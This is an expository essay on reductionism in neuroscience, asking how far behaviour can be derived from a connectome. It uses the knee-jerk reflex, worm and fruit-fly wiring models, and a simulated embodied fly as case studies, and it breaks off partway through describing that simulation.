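# Reductionism in explaining minds: whether behaviour can be derived from the wiring of a brain or network

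## What would it mean to derive behaviour from wiring?

Reductionism is the view that the parts of a thing and their interactions explain the facts about the whole. Applied to minds, it has mostly been a view about cells. In the late nineteenth century, anatomists accepted that the brain is made of separate cells, called neurons, rather than one continuous mesh, and from the 1950s physiologists could record from inside single neurons. Many of them expected that a full account of the cells would fully explain the animal's behaviour. The biologist Francis Crick wrote in 1994 that a person's joys, memories and sense of free will are nothing more than the activity of a great many nerve cells.

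Two developments have made this easier to test. Researchers can now produce a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the synapses that connect them. Engineers also train artificial neural networks in which every number is recorded. Suppose someone had the complete wiring, meaning a list of which units connect to which. Could they work out what the animal or network would do, including what it does unprompted? The answer depends largely on what "work out" means and on what else they would need besides the wiring.

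A neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage, and if it passes a threshold the neuron fires an action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets another cell at a junction called a synapse, where there is usually a narrow gap. The pulse makes the end of the axon release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and acts on receptors in the receiving cell. An excitatory synapse brings that cell closer to firing, while an inhibitory one holds it back, and the strength of the synapse is the size of this effect. An artificial unit is much simpler. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. If such a unit has inputs of 2 and 3, weights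 of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 4, its output is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. With a bias of 1, the sum is −1 and the output is zero. Training a network means adjusting its weights and biases until its outputs are close to the ones its designers want.

### A behaviour that wiring does explain

When a doctor taps the tendon just below the kneecap, the lower leg kicks. The route from tap to kick is short enough to follow cell by cell and includes only one synapse in the spinal cord. The tap stretches the quadriceps, the muscle at the front of the thigh. Inside the muscle are spindles, small length sensors wrapped in the endings of a sensory nerve fibre called the Ia afferent. The stretch changes the voltage in those endings, and this sets off action potentials that travel along the fibre into the spinal cord, as the teaching notes of King's College London describe. Some of the fibre's branches end there, directly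 on the motor neurons of the stretched muscle. The synapses are excitatory, so the motor neurons fire, and their axons carry the pulses to the muscle, which contracts.

The same fibre has a second branch, which Knierim, in *Spinal Reflexes and Descending Motor Pathways*, traces to an inhibitory interneuron (a neuron that connects other neurons). This interneuron suppresses the motor neurons of the opposing muscle at the back of the thigh. Without it, both muscles might contract at once and work against each other.

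This counts as an explanation because it also covers cases that have not happened. If the sensory fibre is cut, the tap should produce no kick, although the muscle still works. If the interneuron is removed, the kick should meet resistance. Anyone who can read the diagram can derive these predictions from it.

Even so, the diagram contains more than wiring. Whoever drew it also marked which synapses excite and which inhibit, and assumed that the sensory fibre drives the motor neuron hard enough to make it fire. If the excitatory and inhibitory labels were swapped, the same connections would predict that the knee bends.

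The strength of a reflex also varies from moment to moment. Knierim's example is the flexor reflex, which pulls a hand away from something painful. A cook who lightly touches a dish that may be hot will often jerk back from mild warmth, because fibres descending from the brain have lowered the reflex's threshold. The same cook, carrying a dish that turns out to be very hot, holds on until reaching the table, because the descending fibres now suppress the reflex. According to notes from Columbia University, the descending signal excites or inhibits an interneuron, which changes how much the other inputs can affect the motor neuron. In some cases a reflex reverses direction. A larger wiring diagram would show the descending fibres but not whether they are active at a given moment. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, who did much of the early work on reflexes, thought in 1906 that a simple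 reflex was "probably a purely abstract conception", since every part of the nervous system connects with the rest.

### The general form

What the reflex needed, any behaviour needs, and two lines of mathematics cover it:

dx/dt = f(x; W, θ, u) + noise

y = g(x)

Here x is the state, the activity of all the units at one moment together with any chemical or stored conditions that affect what happens next, and dx/dt is how fast the state is changing. W is the wiring. θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that fix how units and connections respond. In a brain these are synaptic strengths, thresholds and time constants, and in an artificial network they are weights and biases. The input u is whatever arrives from outside, such as light or the stretch of a muscle. The function f is the rule that turns all of these into a change of state, and g turns the state into behaviour y. For an animal,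 g has to include muscles and a skeleton. To obtain behaviour, one starts from a known state, uses f to find how that state is changing, takes a small step, and repeats. Most artificial networks change in separate steps, so f gives the next state directly. In a moving animal, u also depends on y, because turning the head changes what the eyes receive, so a full derivation would also need a model of the surroundings.

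How little W settles by itself is easy to see with two units, each connected to the other and to nothing else. Let x₁ and x₂ be their activities, counted from rest, and let s be the strength of both connections:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + s·x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + s·x₁

The terms −x₁ and −x₂ make activity fade when nothing sustains it. Adding the two equations shows that the sum, x₁ + x₂, changes at a rate of (s − 1) times its own size. Subtracting them shows that the difference, x₁ − x₂, changes at a rate of −(s + 1) times its own size. The pair's behaviour therefore depends on s, even though the wiring diagram stays the same. If s is 0.5, both rates are negative and the activity from a brief input dies away. If s is 1.5, the sum grows, and in units with a maximum level of activity it would climb to that maximum and stay there, which is a crude memory of the input. If s is −1.5, each unit inhibits the other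 and the difference grows until the unit that started slightly more active shuts the other down, which is a crude choice.

Wiring doesn't fully determine activity in large networks either. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, from 2026, cites theoretical work in which a fixed wiring diagram was compatible with many different patterns of activity over time. According to the same work, recordings from a small subset of the neurons can narrow the possibilities.

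Loops cause much of the difficulty in deriving behaviour from wiring. In the stretch reflex, the signal can be followed in one direction, from sensor to muscle. Jia and Parker (2016) simulated a small circuit in which one neuron inhibited an output neuron. When every connection ran forwards, making the inhibitory neuron more active lowered the output, as one would expect from the diagram. When they added excitatory feedback from the output neuron to the neuron that drove the circuit, more inhibition made the output oscillate. As the output fell, so did the drive to the inhibitory neuron, which allowed the output to rise again.

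*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) uses a model of the fly's visual system that shows how these quantities differ. The model's wiring comes from the fly connectome and has 45,669 units and about 1.5 million connections. It has only 734 trained parameters and 2,959 fixed ones, so most connections share parameters with others. The input is a moving image, and a decoder, serving as g, reads the direction of motion from the activity of the central cells. Because the wiring and the parameters are specified separately, the researchers could replace the fly's wiring with a random or rewired graph and keep the same set of parameters, which nobody can do in a real fly.

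### What is available for a brain and for an artificial network

Wiring diagrams are the best description of a brain that anyone has, and they exist only for small animals or for pieces of larger ones. The 2026 review *Connectomes* calls the wiring diagram necessary but not sufficient for simulating a brain, and lists what modellers have to add from elsewhere. They infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from the neurotransmitter they predict the cell uses, and errors in that prediction carry into the simulation. They estimate a connection's strength from its number of synapses, using an assumed scale that is probably not linear. The usual simple models also leave out each cell's intrinsic excitability and how its branches combine their inputs.

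Even knowing the transmitter would not always reveal whether a synapse excites or inhibits. GABA, the standard inhibitory transmitter, can excite a cell, depending on how much chloride the cell contains at the time. Some signals also bypass synapses, through transmitters that drift in the fluid between cells and through electric fields that affect neighbouring neurons. The maps can't show the network's state either, because anatomists make them from preserved tissue, which has no activity left to record.

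With an artificial network, unlike with a brain, whoever has the files knows the wiring and every weight and bias exactly. They also choose the input, and can record the activity of every unit at every step and any random numbers the program draws. If they still can't explain the network's behaviour, missing data cannot be the reason, which is why artificial networks belong in an inquiry that began with brains.

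### Fixed, predicted, explained

People who say that behaviour comes down to neurons may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

They may mean that the physical parts fix the behaviour. Philosophers call this supervenience, which means that there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower one. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience*, two tables cannot differ in solidity unless they also differ in some other respect, such as what they are made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines determination in terms of sameness: the parts determine the whole if sameness in the parts guarantees sameness in the whole. The two-unit example rules out behaviour supervening on wiring alone. It is much more plausible that behaviour supervenes on the complete physical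 situation, and few scientists doubt it. But if the noise in the equation is truly random, the present situation fixes only the probabilities of what the animal does next.

Supervenience can also hold trivially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience gives the example that being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo supervenes on being dusty. Nothing can have the impossible property, so no two things can differ in it, whether or not they differ in dustiness. This satisfies the definition even though dustiness is irrelevant. A true supervenience claim establishes that things can't differ in one set of properties without differing in another, but it doesn't explain why.

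Prediction also requires someone to have accurate enough values and a computer that can run f forward. A simulation that gives the right answer is still a prediction, even if nobody can follow the reasons. Derivation, as the word is used here, further requires that nobody used the behaviour itself to build the model. A modeller who adjusts the parameters until a simulated insect walks has not derived walking from the insect's wiring. The fly model has the same limit, since training sets its 734 adjustable parameters for the task of detecting motion.

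Explaining a behaviour means showing why it occurs and how it would differ if something changed. A fully specified model can reproduce a behaviour without providing that explanation. In 2005 Greenberg and Manor modelled the pyloric network, a very small group of neurons in crustaceans that produces a steady rhythm and may be the best understood neural circuit. Their detailed model had five types of neuron and almost 50 coupled differential equations. They had specified every quantity in it, so the equations determined the rhythm, and running them produced it. They established that the normal rhythm depended on a particular potassium current combined with synapses that weaken under repeated use. But the full model was too complicated for them to work out why that combination mattered, so they went back to a simpler one to find the mechanism.

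A reductionist can reply that the parts did explain the rhythm in the end, since the simpler model was also made of neurons and currents. That seems right, but the explanation came from deciding which parts to leave out, and the complete list of parts did not settle that. How much more an explanation should contain is disputed. The best-known proposal is David Marr's, which distinguishes what a system computes, how it does so and what it runs on.

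### Kinds of reductionism

The word "reductionism" also covers several doctrines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) cautions that none of them straightforwardly entails another.

Ontological reductionism is the view that each organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. Its weaker form, that every particular biological process is some particular physical process, is the default among biologists and philosophers. Vitalism, the older opposing view that living things run on forces of their own, now interests mainly historians. Methodological reductionism is the advice to study a system at the lowest level possible. Some philosophers of biology accept that a brain is all molecules but still think this is bad advice. They argue that working only from the bottom leads researchers to overlook features of the larger system.

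Theory reductionism concerns bodies of knowledge. In its classic statement, from 1961, Ernest Nagel held that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's. But the two theories often use different terms. No law about molecules contains the word "temperature", so laws about temperature can't be derived from laws about molecules without a statement linking the two, such as that the temperature of a gas corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Nagel called such a link a coordinating definition; most philosophers now call it a bridge law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, he allowed that the link might be a matter of meaning, convention or empirical fact, and philosophers still disagree about whether it has to state an identity or only a regular correlation.

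Behaviour needs bridge laws too. The link is trivial for the knee jerk, because a contracting quadriceps straightens the leg. But g outputs only muscle forces or numbers, so someone has to say which patterns of movement count as "looking for food". This is harder if many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

Daniel Dennett drew a further distinction in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), between good reductionism and greedy reductionism. Good reductionists explain a thing through its parts and their interactions, without appealing to miracles. Greedy reductionists try to do this too quickly and skip whole layers of theory. His standard example was the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain all of mentality, in pigeons and people, by one simple process of learning from reward and punishment. Dennett accepted Skinner's refusal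 to invoke anything supernatural but objected to how much he left out between the learning rule and the behaviour. By this standard, the single-synapse account of the knee jerk is good reductionism, because there is almost nothing to skip between the synapse and the kick. An account of a chess move that went straight from potassium currents to the sacrifice of a bishop would be greedy, even if it described every current correctly.

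## What does a complete wiring diagram predict?

The knee jerk has few enough parts to follow on paper. A whole nervous system has too many, so researchers test a complete wiring diagram by building a model from it and comparing the model with living animals. They have done this in a worm and a fruit fly, and the results look contradictory. The worm's wiring predicted poorly how activity spreads through its head, while most predictions from simple models based on the fly's wiring were correct.

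### The maps that exist

In 1986 researchers published the first connectome, of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. According to *Connectomes*, they had spent a decade tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron-microscope images.

Nearly forty years passed before anyone did the same for the brain of an adult fly. The 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. It stops at the neck, so it shows only the first stretch of the axons that run down to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. Two maps from 2026 include the nerve cord. One, published in *Nature* in June, covers a female's brain and nerve cord together, and the other, from September, covers the whole central nervous system of a male. There are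 also maps of a few larvae, including those of the sea squirt and the fruit fly. For mammals, there are maps of only parts of the brain. A mouse brain has roughly 700 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain about 850,000 times as many.

Researchers can make some predictions just by reading the map closely. The fly has two channels of visual neurons, LC10a and LC10c, that carry information about fly-sized objects. In the connectome, each channel excites a cell that inhibits the other channel. This is the mutual inhibition of the two-unit example, with an extra cell on each side, and it suggested that the two channels work as a toggle switch. The switch also connects with neurons that control aggression, so the researchers predicted that an aggressive state would act on it. Experiments confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on the switch.

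The worm's wiring diagram has been harder to interpret. A touch on the tail makes the worm speed up, and in the 1980s biologists worked out which neurons this requires by killing neurons with a laser and touching the worm again. The sensory neurons in the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes, called PVC, was essential. It receives just two ordinary synapses from the sensory neurons and two gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly from one cell to another. The diagram had narrowed the search to 11 candidates, but choosing the one with the most synapses would have given the wrong answer.

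### What the maps leave out

Besides strengths and excitability, modellers have to add whether each synapse excites or inhibits. This is hard because many neurons send both kinds of signal. In the mammalian retina, starburst amacrine cells release GABA, which usually inhibits, as well as acetylcholine, which usually excites. In the worm, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through the transmitter glutamate, but its overall effect on AIY is excitatory because it also releases a neuropeptide (a small protein that acts as a signal). The map also doesn't show how long a signal lasts or how experience has changed a synapse. Each map describes one individual, and anatomists have mapped only a handful of worms. Some synapses appear in one of these worms but not in the others.

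The largest omission may be the signals that travel outside synapses. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) estimated the extent of this signalling for the monoamines, a family of chemicals that includes dopamine and serotonin. They used gene-expression data to draw a possible link from each neuron that releases a monoamine to every neuron with a receptor for it. Only 18 neurons release monoamines, but about 83% of the worm's neurons have at least one monoamine receptor. Of the 1,940 links, 96% join neurons with no synapse or gap junction between them. Of the 114 neurons with a receptor for tyramine, one of the four monoamines, only seven receive a synapse from a neuron that releases it.

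These are possible links, because Bentley and colleagues assumed that any neuron with the receptor can respond, however far it is from the source. In practice, too little of the chemical may reach it. The monoamines are also the smaller part of the problem, since the worm has more than 250 known or predicted neuropeptides.

### One wiring, several outputs

Many of these chemicals are neuromodulators, which change how neurons and synapses respond without changing the wiring. In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) asked what else one needs to know about a circuit whose connections are known. Drawing on small invertebrate circuits, they stressed neuromodulation, the dynamics of individual neurons, and parallel routes through the same network.

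The best example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 27 neurons that moves a crab's stomach. It contains the pyloric network described earlier, whose rhythm runs continuously. It also produces the gastric mill rhythm, which starts only when neurons elsewhere send modulators into the ganglion. The two circuits are drawn separately in textbooks, but their neurons are heavily interconnected, and many of them can switch from firing in time with one rhythm to firing in time with the other without any change in the wiring.

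Modulators can alter every neuron and every synapse in the ganglion. Some synapses visible in the anatomy have no effect until a modulator strengthens them. A modulator can also make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, which changes the rhythm even if no synapse changes. In the general equation, modulators change θ while W stays fixed. One could instead treat the modulators as part of the state x, which would keep θ fixed, but one would still have to measure them.

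Experimenters have shown how much depends on θ with only two cells. They took two neurons from the ganglion that don't normally connect and used a computer to inject into each one the current that an inhibitory synapse from the other would have produced. The two neurons began to fire alternately. When the experimenters changed the strength of the artificial synapses, the length of the cycle changed greatly. It also changed greatly when they left the synapses alone and altered one of the currents that flow through the cell's own membrane. (The converse also happens, with different parameters giving the same rhythm.)

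The worm has circuits like this too. Its ADL sensory neurons detect a pheromone that other worms release. Their chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while their gap junctions with a neuron called RMG encourage the worm to join the others. A certain neuropeptide receptor, when active, damps RMG, which shuts off the second route and leaves the first working. Someone with only the connectome would find the wiring for both behaviours but couldn't tell which one a given worm would show. Vertebrates also have such circuits. Around dawn, some cells in the retina release dopamine, which closes gap junctions on the pathway from the rods and shifts the eye from night vision to day vision.

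### Testing the worm's wiring

None of this shows how far off a prediction from wiring would be, since modulation might only adjust the details. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found out by measuring what happens in the rest of the worm's head when a single neuron becomes active. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a small spot of light and glow more brightly when calcium rises inside them, a sign of activity. They held each worm still but awake for up to 40 minutes, stimulating one neuron every 30 seconds and recording the others.

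Using 113 worms, the researchers measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, which is 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, about 6%, stimulating the first neuron changed the activity of the second reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test, and the researchers called these pairs functionally connected. The data established that some of the remaining pairs were not connected, but for many others the result was inconclusive, often because the second neuron responded on some occasions and not on others.

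Neurons joined directly by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were functionally unconnected.

That comparison is a slightly unfair test of the wiring, because a signal can also travel by indirect routes, and one route may cancel another. Randi and colleagues therefore built a model of the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene expression, made standard assumptions about how fast neurons respond, and then stimulated each neuron in the model as they had in the worm. Pairs of neurons with large responses in the model did tend to have larger responses in the worm. But the model predicted the actual sizes of the responses very poorly, with an R² below zero. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better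 than guessing the average response every time, so this model did worse than that guess. The fit was this poor even though the researchers converted the model's voltages into the brightness measured by the microscope using whatever single factor made the match best.

The obvious explanations are that the model has the right connections but the wrong strengths and signs, or that it is missing connections. To test the first, the researchers replaced the strengths and signs they had taken from anatomy and gene expression with values fitted to their own measurements, without adding any connections to the map. Agreement improved but was still poor. If wrong values were the only problem, the fitting should have fixed it, unless the model's other simplifications were at fault.

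To check for missing connections, they tested worms with a defective *unc-31* gene, which have trouble releasing neuropeptides and monoamines from packets called dense-core vesicles. In 18 of these mutants, the spread of activity matched the wiring better than in normal worms. So some of the mismatch in normal worms comes from signals that bypass the synapses. But the match was poor in the mutants too, so those signals can't account for all of the mismatch.

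The neuron RID illustrates what the map misses. It has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the model predicted that stimulating it would not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms all three responded strongly, and in the mutants the responses shrank or vanished. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The researchers searched the whole data set for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and demonstrably unconnected in the mutants, and found 53. Most biologists had thought of peptides as slow signals that adjust a circuit over minutes. In these pairs the signals were about as fast as in other pairs, and some took less than a second.

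The experiment has limits. The engineered worms move at less than a fifth of the normal speed even when free, so signals may spread differently in them. The model's timing assumptions could also be wrong, which would make the wiring seem a worse predictor than it is. Neither limit explains the wired pairs with no effect or the unwired pairs with a strong one, since those results don't depend on the model.

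Randi and colleagues also recorded spontaneous activity, which is what the neurons do without stimulation. They used other worms, again held still, and tried to predict which neurons' activity would rise and fall together. Synapse counts predicted this badly, and the model built from the connectome did somewhat better. The best predictions came from a simulation in which each neuron affected the others as measured in the stimulation experiment.

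The researchers predicted which neurons are active together on average, which is much less than predicting what a worm will do next. A simulation of this kind also stays inactive until something starts it, so they had to drive some of its neurons artificially. They got the best match by driving a particular set of six. The measured responses therefore describe how activity spreads once it has begun, but not where it comes from.

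### Fitting a worm model to recordings

Later modellers have mostly accepted that the numbers have to come from recordings. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled the 15 neurons that seem most important for switching between crawling forwards and backwards. Each one obeys an equation of this form:

τ dxᵢ/dt = h(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(xⱼ, 0)

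Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i. The function h pulls each neuron towards either high or low activity. The middle term represents the gap junctions, which draw connected neurons towards the same level of activity. The last term represents the chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron is above its average activity. Aᵢⱼ can be positive or negative.

The connectome supplies the gap-junction strengths G and determines which entries of A are zero. Morrison and Young fitted the remaining entries of A, and a separate offset for each neuron, to 22 whole-brain recordings. They then chose τ so that the model would switch as often as real worms do. The model also needs input from 112 other neurons, so they fed it those neurons' recorded activity.

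The model alternates between forward and backward states at irregular intervals, much as the worm does. This improves on at least two earlier network models of the worm, which settled into a cycle in which every neuron repeated with the same period. The model is also useful for finding out which neurons cause the switch between states. It is less useful as a test of what wiring predicts, because the wiring was used to rule out connections, while recordings supplied most of the numbers and the real activity of 112 neurons drove the switching. The model also omits the connections that run back from the 15 neurons to those 112, so it can't explain their activity.

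### Taste and grooming in the fly

After the worm, one might expect a model of the fly built from little more than its wiring to fail badly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one with 127,400 neurons, and it did well. (The company Eon Systems has since connected the model to a simulated body.)

Every neuron in it follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule, one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron that fires pulses:

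T dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest)

τ dg/dt = −g

The voltage v leaks back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts, and the input g pushes it away. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Each time a neuron fires, the g of every neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per excitatory synapse or falls by the same amount per inhibitory synapse. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once.

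The value 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier work on flies and the number of synapses from the connectome. They used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether its connections excite or inhibit. The model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, neuron shape and internal states such as hunger, and every neuron is silent until something excites it.

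The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 attempts, so the result depended on the fly's particular wiring.

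In a larger test, researchers activated each of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region, first in the model and then, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, and four of those did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but only 14 types moved the proboscis in the flies, so predicting "no movement" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. The 10 correct predictions of movement are much better evidence than the overall percentage, because a random choice of 11 types would have included only one or two that moved the proboscis.

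Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% agreed with experiment. The figure is 84% without the 106-type screen, which included many easy negatives. Most of these predictions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a neuron responds to water, or whether silencing it makes flies extend the proboscis less often. The researchers did not expect the model to predict firing rates accurately. The 91% therefore measures how often the model was right about a neuron's role in a few chosen circuits, not how much of the fly's behaviour the wiring explains.

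Some of the successful predictions were surprising, though. Biologists had thought that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would tend to stop the fly from extending its proboscis, and that strong sugar would overcome their effect but not that of bitter-sensing neurons. All of this proved correct. Another surprise came from the grooming circuit, where two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. From these direct connections alone, one would expect both groups to excite it. In the model only the first group did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result, probably because the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that act on the grooming neuron.

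Some of the model's failures may come from what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but it has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a third that drives MN9. In a living fly Scapula may be active all the time, so inhibiting it lets the proboscis extend. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, is important for feeding in the fly but not in the model. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. This suggests that Usnea works at least partly through neuropeptides, which the model lacks.

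### Motion vision in the fly

The trained model of the fly's visual system mentioned earlier is different. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built it from 64 types of neuron. They did not know how strongly a synapse between any two types acts or how quickly each type responds. They fed the network videos and adjusted these unknown values until a decoder could determine from the network's activity how each part of the image was moving. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

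They used no recordings from flies in the training, so they could compare the finished model with recordings from 26 published studies, and the agreement was good. Some neurons in the fly's eye respond mainly when the light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer, and experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction from a set of the best models was right for all 32. The models also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which detect motion in particular directions, and the mechanism behind T4 was close to the one physiologists had found. Fast excitation arrives from one place and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring one, so an edge moving one way triggers the excitation before the inhibition can stop it.

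Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to detect motion, so they assumed that function rather than deriving it from the wiring. The agreement is still a strong result, because they trained the network on its overall output and tested its predictions about individual cells. But the method would not help with a circuit whose function nobody knew.

They also checked how much the wiring contributes without training, by giving the network the full connectome and random values for the unknown parameters. The untrained network still predicted well which cells prefer brightening and which prefer dimming. That preference depends mostly on how many inhibitory synapses lie on the path from the eye, and the model already specified which synapses are inhibitory. The network predicted direction poorly because direction depends on timing, which the connectome doesn't contain. Training also failed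 when the network had only the connections between cell types, not those between single cells.

### Why one wiring allows many dynamics

Training networks with the same wiring on the same task did not produce the same parameters each time. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network, which fell into three groups according to how a cell called T4c responded to motion. In one group it responded to upward motion, as it does in the fly. In another it responded to downward motion, and in the third it had no preferred direction. The group that matched the fly was only slightly better at the task, with an average error of 5.297, compared with 5.316 for the group in which T4c responded to downward motion.

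Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in general in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They simulated pairs of networks in which a "teacher" represents the brain and a "student" has the same connections but neurons with different properties, as a modeller's would when only the connectome is known. They found that sharing the wiring often did little to make the student's activity resemble the teacher's. Once they trained the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity tended to match that of the unrecorded neurons too.

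Recording a few neurons can reveal what the others are doing because neurons are connected in loops. An unrecorded neuron affects the recorded ones, so their activity contains information about it. The two-unit circuit from earlier is a small example. Suppose a modeller knows that the two units connect to each other with the same strength s, but doesn't know s. The modeller nudges the first unit and records only that one. Its activity soon settles into steady growth. From the growth rate, the modeller can calculate that s is either 1.5 or −1.5, but not which, because whatever leaves the first unit and returns has passed through both connections, and s × s is the same in either case. One reading from the second unit gives the sign of s, since that unit's activity rises if s is positive and falls if s is negative. The modeller can then calculate the rest of the second unit's activity without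 recording it.

The fly model behaves in the same way. Selecting only the versions in which T4c prefers upward motion was enough to give two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, the correct preferences for brightening or dimming. In the versions where T4c preferred the opposite direction, those preferences were reversed too.

How well a wiring diagram predicts activity also depends on how sparse the connections are. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, whose true activity they knew. They copied each network's connections without the strengths, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Sparse wiring helps because each absent connection leaves one fewer strength to guess. When they also had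 rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was. The result for sparse networks is encouraging for brains, since most pairs of neurons in a brain are not connected.

### Why the worm and the fly differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers asking different questions. Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be in every pair of neurons they could measure, and scored the model on all the pairs together. Shiu and colleagues asked mostly yes-or-no questions about two circuits, which they chose because biologists already knew the sensory neurons and the output. Those circuits are longer than the knee-jerk reflex but similar to it, with a strong stimulus, a few steps and a clear action. The worm model also does better on coarse questions, since the pairs it predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly.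 The fly model would probably do worse if scored on exact firing rates, which its makers warned against trusting.

Biology probably also accounts for some of the difference. The worm is so small that a peptide can diffuse between neurons fast enough to act almost like an ordinary transmitter. Randi and colleagues suggest that this may work less well in larger brains. Most worm neurons also don't fire all-or-nothing pulses. Their voltage varies continuously, so small errors in strength may pass from cell to cell where a threshold would have blocked them, though this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested. But the fly has neuropeptides too, and leaving them out probably produced the wrong prediction for Usnea. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly wherever neuromodulation or constant background inhibition is important, and they cite the worm results as a reason.

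Unlike the other two, the motion model was built using knowledge of what the circuit is for. There is no obvious way to do the same for a whole worm, because a worm's head doesn't have one task on which to train a model, and its neurons take part in different behaviours at different times.

The cleanest way to separate these explanations would be to repeat the worm experiment in the fly, but the fly's brain has around ten billion pairs of neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make this manageable. Experimenters would flash lasers at random onto a few chosen neurons and record others. Because the flashes are random, any link between them and a distant neuron's activity must run through the stimulated neurons, not through a hidden input that both share. The connectome would supply the starting guess. Only about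 0.01% of pairs in the fly's brain have a synapse between them, so the method assumes that the rest have almost no direct effect on each other unless the data show otherwise. In simulations, this reduced the data needed by orders of magnitude. For a neuron like the worm's RID, which has strong effects but almost no synapses, the starting guess would be wrong and the method would need more data to correct it. So far Pospisil and colleagues have tried the method only on simulated flies, so nobody knows how a fly model would score on the test that the worm model failed.

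## What does a simulated animal prove?

The fly models described so far have no body. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a simulated body and released a video in which the fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the simulated fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He credited this to the brain model's few ingredients, little more than signed synapse counts and one simple rule for every neuron. If he is right, a fly's behaviour follows from its wiring with very little added.

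### How the Eon fly works

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that starts with an event in the virtual world. When dust builds up, the program activates the brain model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons. When a leg or the proboscis touches sugar, the program activates sugar-sensing neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through its roughly 140,000 neurons.

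Next the program reads the activity of a few neurons whose roles biologists already knew. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. For feeding, the program reads MN9, the proboscis motor neuron. The program turns these readings into simple commands for ready-made movement controllers, which move the 87 joints of a body model called NeuroMechFly for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

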